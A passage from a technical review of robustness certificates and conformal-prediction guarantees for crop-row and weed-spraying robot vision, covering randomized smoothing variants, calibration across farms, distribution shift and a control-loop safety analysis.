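| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The certificate applies to g, not f, so a manufacturer who wants the guarantee must install the voting procedure on the machine. The manufacturer must also train f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones will usually fail on heavy noise.

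### Why a brighter image lies outside the ball

If a passing cloud changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.1, the change has an L2 length of 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8, about 78 times the radius of 0.5. Certifying a change of this length with 100,000 unanimous votes would require σ to exceed 10. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so such noise would make the image almost unrecognisable to the network.

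The noise moves the image much further than the cloud does. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 194 from the original. But the noise raises some values and lowers others, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average brightness, which differs from the original's by only about 0.001. The vote therefore includes no noticeably brighter images. In any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, which is why the certified radius is also a small multiple of σ.

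Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise and have four times the radius. But the length of the brightness change also grows fourfold, from 9.7 to 38.8, so a sharper camera does not bring the brighter image any closer to being certified.

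### Noise on the parameters of a change

Smoothing can certify robustness to the change in brightness caused by a passing cloud if it adds noise to the image's overall brightness rather than to each pixel separately. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) presents such a framework, called transformation-specific smoothing (TSS).

For brightness, each copy is x + b, where b is a single random number added to every pixel. The theorem then applies to b. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the lower bound on p is 0.9, the vote stays the same for every brightness change up to 0.128. A change of 0.128 has an L2 length of nearly 50, while pixel noise gave a radius of 0.64 with the same share of votes.

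The theorem requires successive changes to add up, so that brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. Brightness changes add up this way until a pixel reaches its maximum value, so low sun is a problem here too.

The thesis also treats contrast, blur and shifts, alone and in combination, and derives bounds for several kinds of random noise. Exponential noise is never negative, so it suits changes that can only increase, such as added haze. If the distance for every pixel is known, haze of density b₁ followed by haze of density b₂ has the same effect as haze of density b₁ + b₂. For exponential noise with mean m, the worst-case argument gives a radius of m ln(1/(2(1 − p))). With a mean of 0.02 per metre and p = 0.9, the vote would hold for any added haze up to 0.032 per metre. The earlier difficulties with distances and dust still apply.

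Rotations do not add up exactly, so turning an image by 10 degrees and back does not restore the original, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and slightly blurs the image. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) bound this error and nest one vote inside another. The outer vote uses random angles, while the inner vote uses pixel noise and must have a certified radius larger than the error. If each vote needed 1,000 copies, a single certificate would take a million runs of the network.

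This method can reach 73 per cent certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. The figure depends on an error bound estimated from a collection of images, so it applies to images from that source on average and does not guarantee the result for each image.

A robot needs a guarantee for each individual image, but it receives only the rotated version. With pixel noise, the certificate for the received image also covers the original if the two lie within R of each other. This reasoning fails for rotation because interpolation changes pixel values, so rotating the image back does not exactly restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate the range of values that each original pixel could have had, and bound the interpolation error over all those possible originals.

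Smoothing over camera motion follows the same principle. A program renders the scene from many randomly displaced viewpoints, the network classifies each image, and the majority class is the result. The certified radius is a distance or an angle. If the sideways displacement has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the lower bound on p is 0.9, the result stays the same for sideways movements of up to 6.4 cm. Rendering from a point cloud of the plants ahead removes the need for a flat scene, but the scan would have to be accurate, and the leaves may have moved since it was taken.

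### Abstaining pixels and median boxes

Terrain labelling takes a separate vote for each of the 921,600 pixels. If each certificate had a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, a single frame could contain about 920 false certificates on average. SegCertify (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) controls this error for all the pixels together. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) uses SegCertify to certify which pixels influenced a classifier. According to its summary of the method, a pixel keeps its label only if the winning label's share of the vote exceeds a fixed threshold τ, and otherwise the method abstains. All labelled pixels then have the same certified radius, σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

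The fixed threshold keeps the number of copies manageable. The simplest correction divides the permitted error of 0.1 per cent by the number of pixels, so each pixel is allowed an error of about one in a billion. Even then, a pixel with a unanimous vote passes a threshold of 0.75 after 72 copies and a threshold of 0.95 after 403.

Its successor, AdaptiveCertify, uses a hierarchy of classes. When the votes are too divided to certify a specific label, it tries a broader one before abstaining. If a pixel's votes were split between "rock" and "stump", for example, it could still certify "obstacle". *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of pixels on which each of the two methods abstains for Cityscapes street scenes.

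| Noise σ | Threshold τ | L2 radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% |

Seven per cent of an off-road frame would be about 64,500 pixels. Their position matters more to a vehicle than their number. The vehicle can treat them as impassable and lose little if they lie along the edge between a track and the grass, but it has to slow down or stop if they form a patch in the middle of the track. For a sprayer, spraying every uncertain plant damages the crop, while sparing them all leaves weeds. The hierarchy would not help the sprayer much, since "plant" covers both crop and weeds.

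Boxes and headings are numeric, so they cannot be chosen directly by a vote over the noisy copies. Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced for detectors in 2020, instead takes the median of each number across the copies. If the image changes by a distance D, the new median stays between the Φ(−D/σ) and Φ(D/σ) percentiles of the old values. For D = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

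For CropFollow, the method would run the heading network on many noisy copies of a frame. If the headings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the median could move by at most 1.5 degrees, plus a margin for sampling error. Detectors are harder because each noisy copy may produce a different number of boxes, and the method must decide which boxes belong to the same weed. If the network finds a weed in fewer than half of the copies, no majority supports its box.

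### Noise shaped by similar images

TSS works only for changes that somebody has described in advance. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to learn the relevant changes from data. For each image x, the method works as follows:

1. Find the 500 training images closest to x in L2 distance.
2. Compute their covariance, which describes how strongly their pixel values vary and which values vary together.
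3. Extract the main directions of variation, u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
4. Add noise only along these directions, with a standard deviation of σ√λⱼ in direction j, and hold the usual vote.

Rescaling each direction by its standard deviation makes the noise equal in all directions, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies and gives a radius r. In the original image space, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ in direction j. If r is 0.64, the region extends 2.56 along a direction in which the neighbours have a standard deviation of 4, but only 0.064 where the standard deviation is 0.1.

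Niazi and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiling on 100 photographs from the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92 per cent with manifold smoothing and 45 per cent with ordinary smoothing. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the two methods added very different amounts of noise at the same σ. The ordinary noise had a typical length of 194, while the manifold noise had a length of 30.

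In an appendix, Niazi and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with noise of equal length. At the same setting, ordinary smoothing then reaches 80 per cent and manifold smoothing reaches 91 per cent. Noise restricted to the neighbours' directions, with equal strength in each, reaches 89 per cent, so most of the remaining advantage comes from restricting the directions and little from the shape of the ellipsoid. The advantage is much larger at σ = 1, where manifold smoothing reaches 86 per cent and ordinary smoothing 47 per cent, with noise still of equal length.

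The 45 per cent is also largely an artefact. Under heavy noise the classifier predicted "no smile" for nearly every face, so the figure roughly reflects the share of unsmiling people in the test. Something similar happened when the team labelled parts of the face pixel by pixel. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the share of pixels on which ordinary smoothing abstained fell from 40 per cent to 9, although its labels had become almost useless. A low abstention rate on a farm robot could likewise mean that the network labels everything as soil.

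Equal σ does not give certified regions of equal size either, and their different shapes make them hard to compare. The ball extends equally far in all 150,528 dimensions, but the ellipsoid extends along at most 500 directions and has no thickness in the others. The ellipsoid therefore excludes any image with a detail that no combination of the neighbours can reproduce.

Even an ordinary change of brightness may fall outside the certified region. With the 100 noisy copies used in the experiment, the certified radius r cannot exceed 0.75 at σ = 0.5. To cover a brightness change of 0.1, the neighbours' average brightness would need a standard deviation of at least 0.13. But the method selects neighbours that are close in pixel distance, which favours images of similar brightness.

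The theorem also assumes that the covariance stays fixed at its value for x, whereas a working robot that received a slightly different image would find other neighbours and use different noise. Niazi and colleagues state this assumption and cite earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can make certificates unsound unless the noise varies slowly enough.

The method suits faces unusually well because CelebA photographs are aligned, so an eye in one image lies near an eye in the next. The team acknowledges that pixel distance is less meaningful for raw natural images. In a corn row, the leaves would be arranged differently in each of the 500 nearest images, and combining them would produce faint, overlapping leaves rather than one leaf in a new position. Training on faces without glasses and testing on faces with them also reduced certified accuracy considerably. A crop poses the same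 problem when it grows past the stage shown in the training images.

### Sampling an unchanged network

Smoothing certifies the vote, so it gives no guarantee for a network already installed. Hashemi and colleagues analyse the installed network with a method based on conformal prediction. An engineer chooses a perturbation set and a probability distribution over it, usually uniform. The method runs the network on 4,000 images from this distribution and encloses the outputs in a compact shape. It then draws another 8,000 images, measures how far their outputs fall outside the shape, and enlarges the shape by a margin based on the second-largest error. A pixel counts as robust if its original label keeps the highest score throughout the enlarged shape.

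The result holds with 99.7 per cent confidence for at least 99.9 per cent of images drawn from the same distribution. Up to one image in a thousand may still receive wrong labels, and an attacker or a patch of sunlight could produce such an image. A smoothing certificate, by contrast, covers every image in the ball, and its 99.9 per cent confidence refers only to the estimate of the vote.

On Cityscapes, with a smaller sample and 99 per cent coverage, the method left fewer than 0.08 per cent of pixels undecided, at the same radii where SegCertify abstained on 7 to 39 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ, and much of the improvement may come from covering nearly every image instead of every image. Uniform samples from a high-dimensional ball also share pixel noise's weakness, because their changes nearly cancel out and no sample is noticeably brighter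 or hazier.

But the engineer can choose a more realistic distribution. Hashemi and colleagues describe a changed image as the original plus several fixed patterns, each multiplied by a random coefficient. In one experiment, they darken selected bright pixels. An engineer could instead draw random values for brightness and haze. The guarantee would then apply to plausible outdoor images, provided that they occur in the proportions the engineer assumed.

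In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to unmodified YOLO detectors. They estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for these detectors. Their method first estimates a range for every number in the detector's output. A solver then checks whether, for all outputs within these ranges, a box of the right class still overlaps the object enough after the detector discards duplicate boxes. The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP left out the removal of duplicates. If the check fails, the program estimates whether the network can produce the output that failed and, if not, excludes the region around it.

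With 37,000 samples, the method guarantees with 98 per cent confidence that the detector misses the object in at most 2 per cent of the sampled images. Liu and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by only one or two grey levels, because larger changes made the detectors fail within a few samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the certified overlap differed by about 0.5 on average from the lowest overlap an attack could find, so the bounds are loose. For a sprayer, the method could still show that sensor noise alone seldom makes the detector miss a particular weed.

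### Certificates and security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not by itself make a system secure. A certificate can cover a wrong label, so an image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. Every image receives a certificate even though the classifier recognises nothing, much as with the smile classifier under heavy noise.

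They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip perturbations smaller than the published radius. An attacker can also use a different norm from the one the certificate covers. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.5 rules out successful L-infinity attacks only up to 0.0013, a third of a grey level.

Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image the robot receives has a certified radius larger than ε. The unaltered image lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the label may have been wrong before the attack. They also agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They answer the defence that certification research is still meant for specialists by saying that other people will eventually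 rely on its results.

The risk that certificates leak information to an attacker matters little for a robot in a corn field, because it seldom has an attacker and the weather does not adapt to its weak points. Stable errors, such as following the neighbouring row, matter much more. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a user can act on. A robot could accordingly slow down when the vote is close, without treating a clear vote as proof that it is in the right row.

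### Network runs per frame

The number of network runs largely determines whether a machine can compute a certificate while it works.

| Method | Network runs per image | Reported time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, full certificate | 100,100 | 110 s | label and radius |
| Cohen and colleagues, vote only | 100 | 0.15 s | label without a radius |
| Niazi and colleagues | 130 | about 26 s | label and ellipsoid |
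| Hashemi and colleagues, street scenes from CamVid | 12,000 | 18.3 min on average | robust pixels for 99.9% of sampled images |
| Liu and colleagues | 37,000 | – | lasting detection for 98% of sampled images |

A robot travelling at 0.5 m per second covers 55 m in the 110 seconds it takes to process one frame. Even a computer a hundred times faster would take more than a second per frame. Manifold smoothing runs the network only a few times, but spends most of its time searching for neighbours and calculating their covariance. It also needs the training images stored on the robot.

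The vote alone is more practical. In 0.15 seconds the robot moves 7.5 cm, and the copies can run in parallel. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Successive frames look alike, so a robot's abstentions would probably span several frames in a row, and it would need a way to steer safely until the vote became clear again.

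A robot could also use a smaller certified radius. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, a graphics card could process about 30 noisy copies in the thirtieth of a second between frames. If the previous frame supplied the candidate label and all 30 copies agreed, the radius would be 0.82σ, or about 0.2 for σ = 0.25. That is less than half the size of the change made by rounding a 224 × 224 colour image to 256 levels. A 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate in each frame would also allow about 108 false certificates per hour. Reducing that chance to one in 100 million would shrink the radius to 0.1σ.

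For now, a manufacturer would do better to compute full certificates in advance on labelled test images and use them to help choose between networks. Those images should come from the crop in question. The results of Cohen and colleagues come from web photographs, those of Niazi and colleagues mostly from faces, and those of Hashemi and colleagues from streets and medical scans. In the face-labelling experiment, ordinary noise erased fine features such as eyes and eyebrows first, and it could well erase the thin leaves of a weed seedling in the same way.

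## Error-rate guarantees from labelled field images

Hashemi and colleagues calibrated their method on altered copies of a single image. Conformal prediction more often uses labelled images of many different scenes to produce sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. The engineer doesn't need a formula for haze or leaves, but the new images must resemble the labelled ones in a precise statistical sense, which is hard to ensure on a farm.

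### From scores to a set of labels

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which trains and calibrates on separate images. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it in steps like these:

1. Train the network on one set of labelled images and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits image x badly. A simple choice is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to y.
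3. Compute the score of the true label for each of n calibration images that played no part in training.
4. Sort these scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the permitted error rate.
5. For a new image, return every label with a score of at most q.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, since (1 − 0.1) × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose that score is 0.85. If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.6 for corn, 0.3 for weed and 0.1 for background, the scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the method returns corn and weed because their scores are below the threshold.

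The 999 calibration scores and the score of the new image's true label make 1,000 scores. If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of at least 90 per cent. This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor network produces large sets. For a measured quantity such as heading, the score can be the absolute error. If the 900th smallest calibration error is 4 degrees, the method returns the predicted heading plus or minus 4 degrees.

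The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that with few calibration images, a user who asks for 90 per cent may get about 85. If the images are independent, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 images and 0.9 for 999.

Unlike a robustness certificate, this guarantee does not limit how much an output changes when an image changes. The errors may also cluster in time. In an hour of driving between crop rows, the true heading could lie outside the interval for six consecutive minutes, or 10 per cent of the frames.

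### Spraying 90 per cent of the weeds

Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to spot spraying in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*. They used 510,600 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels from 21 farms in France and other European countries. The images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. Agronomists gave each image one of six labels: corn, rapeseed, sugar beet, sunflower, weed or background. Any image containing a weed was labelled "weed", even if a crop plant was also visible.

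The team adapted a ResNet-50 classifier to these images and compared four nonconformity scores. The table shows what the value of each score would be for the label "weed" on an image with probabilities of 0.5 for corn, 0.3 for weed and 0.2 for background.

| Score | Calculation for "weed" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability | 1 − 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Margin | 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Adaptive prediction sets (APS) | 0.5 + 0.3u, with u random between 0 and 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
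| Penalized inverse probability (PIP) | 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 | 1.2 |

For each class that the network ranks above the one being scored, PIP adds a penalty equal to that class's probability divided by its rank. If "weed" is being scored and ranks first, there is no penalty and PIP equals the inverse probability.

An overall error rate of 10 per cent would not protect a farmer from missed weeds. If weeds appear in 29 per cent of images, the method could miss a third of them and still meet the target, provided it made no other errors. Melki and colleagues therefore calibrate each class separately. They set the threshold for "weed" using only calibration images of weeds, so at least 90 per cent of new weed images should have "weed" in their prediction set.

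A nozzle must either spray or not, so the team tested three rules for turning a set of labels into that decision. "Weed in set" sprays whenever the set contains "weed". "Weed top-1" sprays only if "weed" is the best-fitting label in the set, and "weed singleton" only if it is the sole label. Only "weed in set" keeps the 90 per cent guarantee. That rule compares one score with one threshold, so in effect it makes the network report weeds more readily until 90 per cent of the calibration weeds pass. A developer might make the same adjustment without the theory, but would lack the proof and the small correction for the number of images.

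In the first experiment, all images came from an older part of the database. The team trained on half of them, used a fifth for validation, and split the rest at random into calibration and test images 100 times. All four scores reached about 90 per cent coverage for weeds on average. Inverse probability and PIP gave the most useful sets, about 80 per cent of which contained a single label. With PIP, the rules performed as follows:

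| Rule | Weeds sprayed | Precision | Surface sprayed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed in set | 90% | 0.63 | 40% | 11% |
| Weed top-1 | 76% | 0.75 | 32% | 4% |
| Weed singleton | 70% | 0.83 | 25% | −4% |

Precision, the share of sprayed images that contain a weed, measures waste more clearly than the surplus, which is the surface sprayed minus the 29 per cent with weeds. In the surplus, each missed weed cancels one needless spray. Under "weed in set", 37 per cent of the sprayed images contained no weed, which is about 15 per cent of the whole surface. The sprayer would still use 60 per cent less herbicide than one that treats the entire field. Without any conformal step, the network found 82 per cent of the weeds at a precision of 0.74, so "weed top-1" misses more weeds than the network alone, with almost no gain in precision.

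These figures count images, and an image may contain several weeds. Melki and colleagues also assume that each image matches one nozzle, that the camera captures each plant once, and that no spray drifts. They acknowledge that a moving sprayer usually photographs a plant several times. If it sprayed whenever any of those images was positive, it would probably hit more weeds and waste more herbicide than the table suggests. They did not test the system in a field.

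### When field images are not exchangeable

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one source meet this condition, as do the images in the first experiment, because they were split at random. The close agreement over 100 splits therefore confirms that the method works as intended on shuffled images, but does not test it on images in the non-random order in which a sprayer receives them.

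During a single pass, neighbouring images overlap, the sun moves and dust builds up on the lens. If an engineer calibrates on images from the morning and sprays in the afternoon, the afternoon images differ systematically from the calibration set. A second field may have different soil and weeds, so 10,000 images from the first may represent little more than that one field. A new season brings different growth stages, and crop-row networks have proved sensitive to these.

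The proportions of the classes can also change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed when either the images or the mix of labels changed. Using a separate threshold for each class helps when the mix changes. The guarantee for weeds still holds if a farm has twice as many weeds but they look the same. It fails if the farm has other weed species, because the "weed" class then contains different images.

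*On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such differences can be in ordinary weed detectors. It used mAP50, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. On soybean, a detector trained on drone images of soybean scored 76.8, and one trained on cotton scored 57.8. On cotton, the soybean detector scored 7.5, and the cotton detector scored 37.4. The crops differed as well as the fields, so the differences between two fields of the same crop may be smaller.

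### Ten new farms

In their second experiment, Melki and colleagues tested the system on ten farms from a newer part of the database. They trained the network and calibrated the thresholds using only the older images, so the experiment resembles delivering a finished sprayer to new customers. The table gives the results for "weed in set", with farms ordered by the share of weeds sprayed. The last column, calculated from the surface sprayed and the precision, is the share of the farm's surface that the system would spray where there is no weed.

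| Farm | Surface with weeds | Weeds sprayed | Surface sprayed | Surplus | Sprayed without a weed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 78% | 39% | 22% | 26% |
| 23 | 27% | 85% | 43% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 88% | 43% | 7% | 12% |
| 7 | 22% | 90% | 46% | 24% | 26% |
| 26 | 46% | 90% | 58% | 12% | 17% |
| 10 | 27% | 92% | 39% | 13% | 15% |
| 0 | 42% | 94% | 60% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 94% | 69% | 45% | 47% |
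| 8 | 37% | 94% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 21 | 12% | 94% | 30% | 18% | 19% |

Three farms fall below the target, and at Farm 20 the system misses more than twice as many weeds as permitted. The average across the ten farms is 90 per cent, from which Melki and colleagues conclude that the guarantee carries over to new farms without retraining. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem does not apply to these farms, whose images are not exchangeable with the older ones. The average describes only the ten farms, and given the spread between them, the long-run average for similar farms could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 94 per cent. A good average also doesn't help a farmer whose own farm falls below the target.

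The experiment shows that thresholds from older farms can transfer fairly well. Seven farms reached the target, and herbicide use fell by 31 to 70 per cent compared with treating the whole field. But the average surplus rose from 11 per cent on familiar farms to 20 per cent on new ones. At Farm 5, the system sprayed 69 per cent of the surface to treat weeds on 24 per cent.

Melki and colleagues suggest that larger sets and lower coverage can warn of a poor match. Measuring coverage requires true labels, however, and set size is an unreliable sign. For images of weeds, the average set contained 1.38 labels at Farm 5, where coverage exceeded the target, and 1.39 at Farm 23, where it fell short. Coverage also fell short at Farm 4, where the average set size equalled the average for all ten farms. Farm 7 had very small sets for weeds, and the paper calls its performance exceptionally good, but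 more than half of the spraying there hit no weed.

### Separate thresholds for known conditions

An earlier study by the same group, *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (Melki, Diallo and colleagues, 2023), looked for such differences within a familiar collection. It used 218,000 images, each labelled sunny or overcast, from eight European locations. Combining location and sky condition gave 15 groups, since one location had no overcast images. The classifier, the smaller ResNet-18, was right 68 per cent of the time.

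With a single threshold from the APS score, the sets contained the true label for 90 per cent of all images. Over 100 random splits, however, the average for individual groups ranged from 87.6 per cent at location A under sun to 98.9 per cent at location G under cloud. The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The team instead estimated all the thresholds together by quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile of the scores as a sum of effects:

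threshold = baseline + effect of location + effect of sun + effect of that location under sun.

Coverage in the groups then ranged from 88.7 to 91.8 per cent. Averaged over the 15 groups, set size fell from 2.43 to 2.14 labels, because the sets for many groups had been larger than necessary. For sunny images from location A, it rose from 2.63 to 2.89 labels.

A sprayer could easily use such thresholds, since its location is known and a light sensor can distinguish sun from cloud. But every group needs its own labelled images, and a ninth location would have no threshold. Coverage within each group is also averaged over all labels, so it does not ensure that 90 per cent of the group's weeds get sprayed. Melki and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for the regression version to future work.

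Smaller groups cannot fully solve the problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that coverage for each individual input is impossible if the distribution is continuous and the method makes no assumptions about it.

### Farms as the unit of calibration

A manufacturer who wants a guarantee for new farms can treat each farm, rather than each image, as the basic unit. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a conformal method for grouped data. The method assumes that the new farm is exchangeable with the calibration farms, as if all of them were drawn at random from the same population, and that the images within each farm are exchangeable too.

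*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation. Each of the K calibration farms has a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its images. The remaining 1/(K + 1) belongs to the new farm, whose unknown scores the method treats as infinitely large. An error allowance of 10 per cent therefore requires at least nine calibration farms, however many images each supplies. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the sprayer would treat almost anything. With 20, it is the 94.5th percentile of the weighted calibration scores.

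The 2025 weeding study's older database covers 11 farms, so holding back nine for calibration would have left only two for training. Even with enough farms, the guarantee would apply only to the average error rate across farms, so another farm like Farm 20 could still exceed it.

Labels from the new farm are a more direct solution. In the medical study, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new source restored coverage. A guarantee for weeds requires labelled weeds, and at Farm 21, where weeds cover 12 per cent of the surface, an agronomist would have to check about 8,300 images to find 1,000 weeds. A 90 per cent target requires at least nine labelled weeds, but with only nine, the threshold is again the largest score.

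Mallick and colleagues combine a few early labels from a new group with data from other groups. Their method uses half of the early labels to adapt the score to the new group and adds the other half to the calibration data. The new group is still incomplete, so the method assigns it the final size of another group chosen at random. This assumes that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to the group's characteristics, which could be false if technicians photograph weedy farms more thoroughly. So far the researchers have tested the method on simulations and income data.

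New labels can also improve the network. When Prabhakar and colleagues retrained the cotton detector on 25 labelled soybean images, its score on soybean rose from 57.8 to 80.0. Retraining the soybean detector on 25 cotton images raised its score on cotton only from 7.5 to 9.4. Retraining changes the network's outputs, so the old threshold no longer applies, and the manufacturer needs further labelled images to calibrate a new one.

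### Allowing for a bounded shift

Other methods keep the old calibration data and correct for the difference. The simplest correction gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. If 20 per cent of the calibration images are overcast but 60 per cent of the new ones will be, each overcast image gets a weight of 3 and each sunny one a weight of 0.5. In general, the weight is the ratio of the new probability density to the old one, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. This correction requires the relation between image and label to stay the same, and no weighting can represent a weed species missing from the calibration images.

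*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead bounds how much a shift can reduce coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the result as coverage of at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of distances. Each distance measures how much the probability distribution of the whole data set changes when one calibration image is swapped with the new one. If every distance were 0.12, a target of 90 per cent would guarantee only 78 per cent coverage, the figure observed at Farm 20. The bound explains how such a loss can arise, but a manufacturer would have to know the distances to calculate the bound in advance.

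Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the shift with two numbers. Every score may rise by up to ε, and in addition a share ρ of the images may change arbitrarily. On a farm, ε might represent slightly duller light and ρ an unfamiliar weed species. In the worst case, the required threshold is

the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the old scores, plus ε.

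With 999 calibration images, α = 0.1, ρ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 930th smallest score plus 0.05. If ρ reaches α, the guarantee holds only if the threshold admits every label. With a 10 per cent error allowance, the method therefore cannot protect against an unfamiliar species that makes up a tenth of the weeds.

The researchers work mainly with shifts in the scores. If the scoring function has a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the images change also limits how much the scores change, but they found this limit too loose in practice. For pixel noise added to standard benchmarks, they chose a smaller constant that happened to work. Gendler and colleagues use randomized smoothing to maintain coverage for any change within an L2 ball, which again excludes most changes in weather.

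Their most realistic test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The test images came from cameras in new places, with different light, backgrounds and vegetation. The team measured coverage for many combinations of ε and ρ. The tightest combinations that reached 90 per cent coverage gave prediction sets of about 7 out of 182 animal classes. This shows that two numbers can describe a real outdoor shift, but the team needed the labels of the test images to find the right pair. An engineer with that many labels from a new farm could use them to recalibrate instead.

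Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the unknown part of the shift by measuring some of it. They assume that an observable quantity, such as visibility or traffic density, describes the current conditions. A generative model produces artificial calibration scores for the measured value, and a margin covers the remaining difference between these scores and the real ones. A planner keeps the vehicle outside the regions where other vehicles may be. If the margin is large enough and the planner always finds a solution, the whole journey has at least a 90 per cent probability of being free of collisions.

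The team tested the method in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, using the obstacles' average sideways speed as the observable quantity. They trained the model on five environments and tested the method on those and five others in between. With the margin, the method reached the 90 per cent target in all ten. Artificial scores without a margin led to some collisions when the vehicle planned its route only once, at the start.

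Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the remaining shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few examples of the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions already on record. Using similar conditions might work for a sprayer at a growth stage between two that the manufacturer has photographed. For a new farm, the manufacturer could measure ε and ρ between pairs of earlier farms and allow for the largest values found. This again assumes the new farm differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other.

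## Safety analysis of crop-row robots in simulation

An error of 2 degrees in the estimated heading matters little when a robot is in the middle of its lane, but it can steer a robot that is already near the stalks into the corn. Most of the guarantees described so far ignore this difference because they concern only the network's output. A system-level safety analysis starts from the robot's behaviour and determines how large the network's error can be before the robot leaves its row. Researchers call a formal limit of this kind a perception contract. The limit often varies with the robot's position, and the robot provably stays safe as long as the network's error stays within it.

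### One pass through the control loop

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, analysed a simulated robot that steers between crop rows with CropFollow. They describe its motion as a loop that repeats every 0.05 seconds:

1. The robot has a state, which consists of its position along the row, its distance y to the left of the centre line, and its heading θ, also measured to the left.
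2. The camera records an image that depends on the state and on the environment, such as the crop and its growth stage.
3. The network estimates y and θ from the image.
4. The controller uses these estimates to choose a turning rate.
5. The robot moves to its next state.

The controller combines both values into a single steering error,

s = θ + arctan(0.1 y / v),

where v is the speed in metres per second. On each pass it turns the robot by the estimated value of s in the opposite direction, up to a limit of 1.4 degrees.

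Suppose the robot drives at 1 m per second, parallel to the row and 10 cm left of the centre. Then s is 0.6 degrees, and the robot should turn slightly to the right. If the network's heading estimate is 2 degrees too far to the right, the estimated s is −1.4 degrees and the robot turns left, towards the stalks. CropFollow's average heading error is about this size.

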